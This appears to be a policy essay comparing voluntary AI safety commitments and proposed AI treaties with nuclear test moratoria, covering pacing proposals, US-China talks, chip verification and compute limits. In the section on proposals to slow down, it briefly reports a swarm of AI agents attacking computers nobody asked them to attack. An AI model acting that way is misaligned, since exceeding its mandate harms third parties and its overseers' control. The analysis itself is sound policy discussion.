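At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had exceeded them. In 2025 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

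Companies have since repeatedly revised the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is a conditional pledge, much like the Soviet one of 1959, and OpenAI decides whether a competitor has met the condition. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. According to Time, the company argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued.

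An early dispute concerned the word "experimental". Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, saying the release was experimental. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, Google said it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to decide. American officials had made a similar distinction in 1960, when they classed small nuclear explosions as experiments.

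On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Congress could still turn the accord into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was weighing that option.

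### Proposals to slow down

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

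- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second would need government help, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

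Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf agreed that an unrestrained race was dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself under a plan from the leading company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in November that would include a speed limit on AI self-improvement, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The nuclear equivalent would be fewer, better-supervised tests rather than a moratorium.

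Companies that want to advance at the same pace need a shared way to measure it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would stop at a series of "common limits" until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss figures, which AI companies rarely share, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One was that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without getting closer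 to the limit.

Loss is also hard for others to check, because a competitor cannot measure another company's loss from outside. The negotiators of 1960, by contrast, set their treaty limit in seismic magnitude, which each side could measure with its own instruments.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments went a little further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, setting up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to tell the other.

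As in 1958, each government issued its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts side by side. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. That difference is unlikely to cause a dispute, but it would matter if the two texts differed over which models a limit covered.

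The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology. Three days earlier the United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

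Neither country has yet promised the other that it will refrain from building anything. The incident channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than a moratorium.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

The closest thing to an AI moratorium so far is narrow and mostly secret. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

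In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traces the request to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials also feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

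On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA denied three days later that it was slowing AI down.

This arrangement has the advantages Lipson described. Officials could act within weeks, without a law or a public argument, on a danger that Congress would have needed months to understand. The companies also had reason to be careful, since their business depends on the same encryption. But outsiders do not know what, if anything, the companies promised. China could not rely on such a pause when deciding whether to hold back its own researchers, so a secret arrangement like this cannot serve as one half of a bargain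 between countries.

### Proposals for a treaty

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker drew on the nuclear record to consider how governments could verify rules on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that they could reduce the difficulty of checking compliance to a level that arms control had managed before, but would first have to develop ways of inspecting chips without exposing secrets. He also advised them to build an incomplete system early, with enough authority to close its gaps quickly once the political will appeared.

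When Baker wrote, the largest training runs were an obvious thing to count. Baker's later study with four colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), covers the use of models as well as their training. It describes six largely independent methods, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

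The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. The draft also forbids research that would bring superhuman AI closer or make the rules harder to verify.

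The table places these arrangements on Abbott and Snidal's scale.

| Arrangement | Precision | Legally binding? | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing halt, 1958–1961 | No definition of a test | No | Each government |
| Tactical weapon withdrawals, 1991–1992 | Types of weapon named, no shared count | No | Each government |
| CTBT, 1996 | Detailed procedures, smallest explosions undefined | Yes, once in force | An executive council, once in force |
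| Seoul AI commitments, 2024 | Each company sets its own limits | No | Each company |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Numerical limits on chips and training | Yes, if states adopt it | A new international organisation |

### Giving up a test and giving up a model

A government that stops nuclear testing keeps weapons it hopes never to use and gives up information about them. An AI company that stops training gives up more, because it loses its next product and possibly its lead over competitors. According to Karpf, Anthropic has told investors that it sees a potential market of $30 trillion. The public would also lose something that it did not lose when governments stopped testing, since Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

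The American weapons laboratories accepted the end of testing partly because stockpile stewardship gave them money and interesting work. An AI halt could offer companies something similar. They could keep selling their existing models, and a company with a popular product can earn money for years without replacing it. They could also study those models, and Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

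Stewardship, however, was meant to preserve weapons whose designs the laboratories already knew, while AI companies want to build better models than the ones they have. Much of the research their staff would do during a halt would improve the next model. For example, an engineer who learns to run an old model more cheaply may also have learned how to train a new one with fewer chips.

AI companies could keep their staff together during a pause in training more easily than the weapons laboratories could during the test moratorium. Kennedy argued that a free society could not hold its best scientists on standby for tests that might never come. AI researchers would still have models to run and improve, and their chips would be busy serving customers. A company could probably restart training in weeks, whereas the United States needed almost eight months to return to atmospheric testing. Preparing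 first would therefore give a rival much less of an advantage than it gave the Soviet Union in 1961. Other governments would also get very little warning before a company resumed.

AI researchers whose employer has paused might still leave for a company that has not. Weapons designers at Los Alamos could hardly have joined the Soviet bomb programme when American testing stopped.

### Who would have to comply

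Three governments could stop all nuclear testing in 1958 because no other country had the bomb and they could order their own laboratories to stop. Most AI companies are private, so a government that promised a halt would need a law or considerable influence over the companies to deliver it. Without government backing, companies can bind only themselves. An outsider could still go ahead, as France did in 1960 when it tested its first bomb during the other three countries' moratorium.

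Limits on AI are easier to enforce because only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips. This gives governments a point of control, much as the supply of plutonium does for nuclear weapons. But that control becomes less useful as dangerous models require fewer chips, and the number required keeps falling.

The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests restricted the same explosions in 1990 as in 1974, although designers learned more from each explosion as their instruments improved. An AI limit set as a number of computing operations becomes less restrictive over time, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same result with less calculation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

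At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take a sixth as many next year and about 3 × 10^24 in two years. The table also shows how long the training would occupy 1,000 H100 chips, assuming each completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16 months |
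| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days |

If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the cost of one such model falls from about $140 million to $4 million in two years. Thousands of organisations could then afford one, instead of a few large companies. A fixed limit of 10^26 would therefore allow ever more capable models, and a limit low enough to stop them would apply to more and more people.

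The sixfold estimate is uncertain, and progress might slow if a halt also stopped companies from testing new methods at full scale. At threefold a year, costs would take 25 months to fall to a tenth, instead of the 15 months at sixfold, but they would almost certainly still fall. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold meant to catch systems beyond any that then existed. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that were the most capable of their time.

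MIRI's draft deals with this by letting the new organisation change its limits and by banning research into more efficient training. The ban would be much harder to enforce than the limits, because inspectors can count chips, while an algorithm may be short enough to fit on a page.

### Detecting a breach

Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can detect a nuclear explosion of normal size, even if the tester wants to keep it secret. An AI training run produces no such signal. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate its power supply, but the building looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In this respect, AI development is closer to the tiny experiments at Los Alamos in 1960, which outsiders could not have detected without access to the site.

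So checking depends on access, and companies have begun to grant some. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures for outside evaluators to monitor: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early attempt at such access, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Everyone else therefore has to take METR's word for what that evidence showed. A company might accept this arrangement, but a Chinese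 government would be less likely to accept it from an American group, just as the Soviet Union would not leave inspections to Western staff.

### What one breach would cost

The Soviet Union gained useful data by breaking the first testing halt, but no lasting lead. Designers learn something from a single explosion, but they still have to build the weapon and deploy it in large numbers.

A single forbidden training run would produce a finished model. The developer could use it at once, in as many copies as it had chips to run, and a thief could copy all of it. The model might also help to build its successor. If AI's help doubles the pace of research, a company that worked in secret for six months would gain a year's ordinary progress over competitors that had stopped, and its lead would keep growing until somebody discovered the work.

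This may overstate the danger. Leads in AI have so far lasted months rather than years, and a slightly better model is no more decisive than a slightly better warhead. But governments judge whether to trust a halt by the worst violation they can imagine. The National Academies were able to tell the Senate that the nuclear tests most likely to escape detection would add little to the threat from an experienced nuclear power, but nobody can yet give that assurance about a hidden training run.

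### Informal limits or a treaty?

The main argument for informal limits is that they can be adopted and changed faster than a treaty. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a treaty that takes nine years to negotiate, as START did, would regulate a technology very different from the one that existed when talks began. Companies and officials can tighten an informal limit in an afternoon. Informal limits can also start with the few developers that matter most, and no legislature can block them. The CTBT's supporters have waited thirty years for all 44 named states to ratify it, and most of the good it has done did not depend on its being in force.

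The same flexibility lets companies loosen a limit quickly, and competition has already led them to do so. The informal nuclear halt lasted because the five had tested enough, could detect one another's large explosions and had little to gain from more tests. AI companies are in the opposite position on all three counts. An informal limit on AI might well outlast a treaty, as the promises of 1991 outlasted the missile treaty, but it could last because companies keep weakening it.

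Supporters of a treaty can argue that if one hidden training run could be decisive, governments need inspectors with a right of entry, and private companies need a law that binds them whatever their competitors do. Without that right of entry, two governments can go on contradicting each other indefinitely, as in the dispute over Lop Nur. Karpf's objection to self-regulation also supports a treaty, which would take the decision about limits away from companies with a financial stake in it.

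But a treaty gives inspectors no rights until it enters into force, and if that requires every important state to ratify, any one of them can block it. The drafters could set an easier condition, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, though an AI treaty without the United States or China would restrict very little. They would also have to give some body the power to change the limits every year, and legislatures dislike handing over such power. The president refuses strong regulation at home, so American ratification is very unlikely before 2029.

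A third possibility is to begin with an informal halt and use the time to write a treaty. The CTBT came about roughly this way, after three of the five nuclear powers had already stopped testing. An AI halt could be short and narrow at first, perhaps covering only the largest training runs, while engineers built the inspection tools that Baker described. Even if the treaty never took effect, the tools might keep working, as the test ban's monitoring stations have.

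The first testing halt followed the same plan with less success. Eisenhower allowed a year for a treaty, and the talks were still going on when the Soviet Union resumed testing almost three years later. Informal arrangements can also get in the way of formal ones. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) includes antagonism among the possible relations between the two. For example, a company that has signed a voluntary accord can tell legislators that no law is needed. An AI halt would leave less time to negotiate a treaty than Eisenhower had, because research into better algorithms would continue unless the halt covered it too.

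A country that thinks it is behind when a halt begins may also be less willing to accept it or keep to it. Amodei wants a slower pace that does not sacrifice the American lead, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a halt on those terms. A sense of being behind helped end the first testing halt and keep India out of the CTBT. The United States eased the same problem with France and China by tolerating their last rounds of tests.
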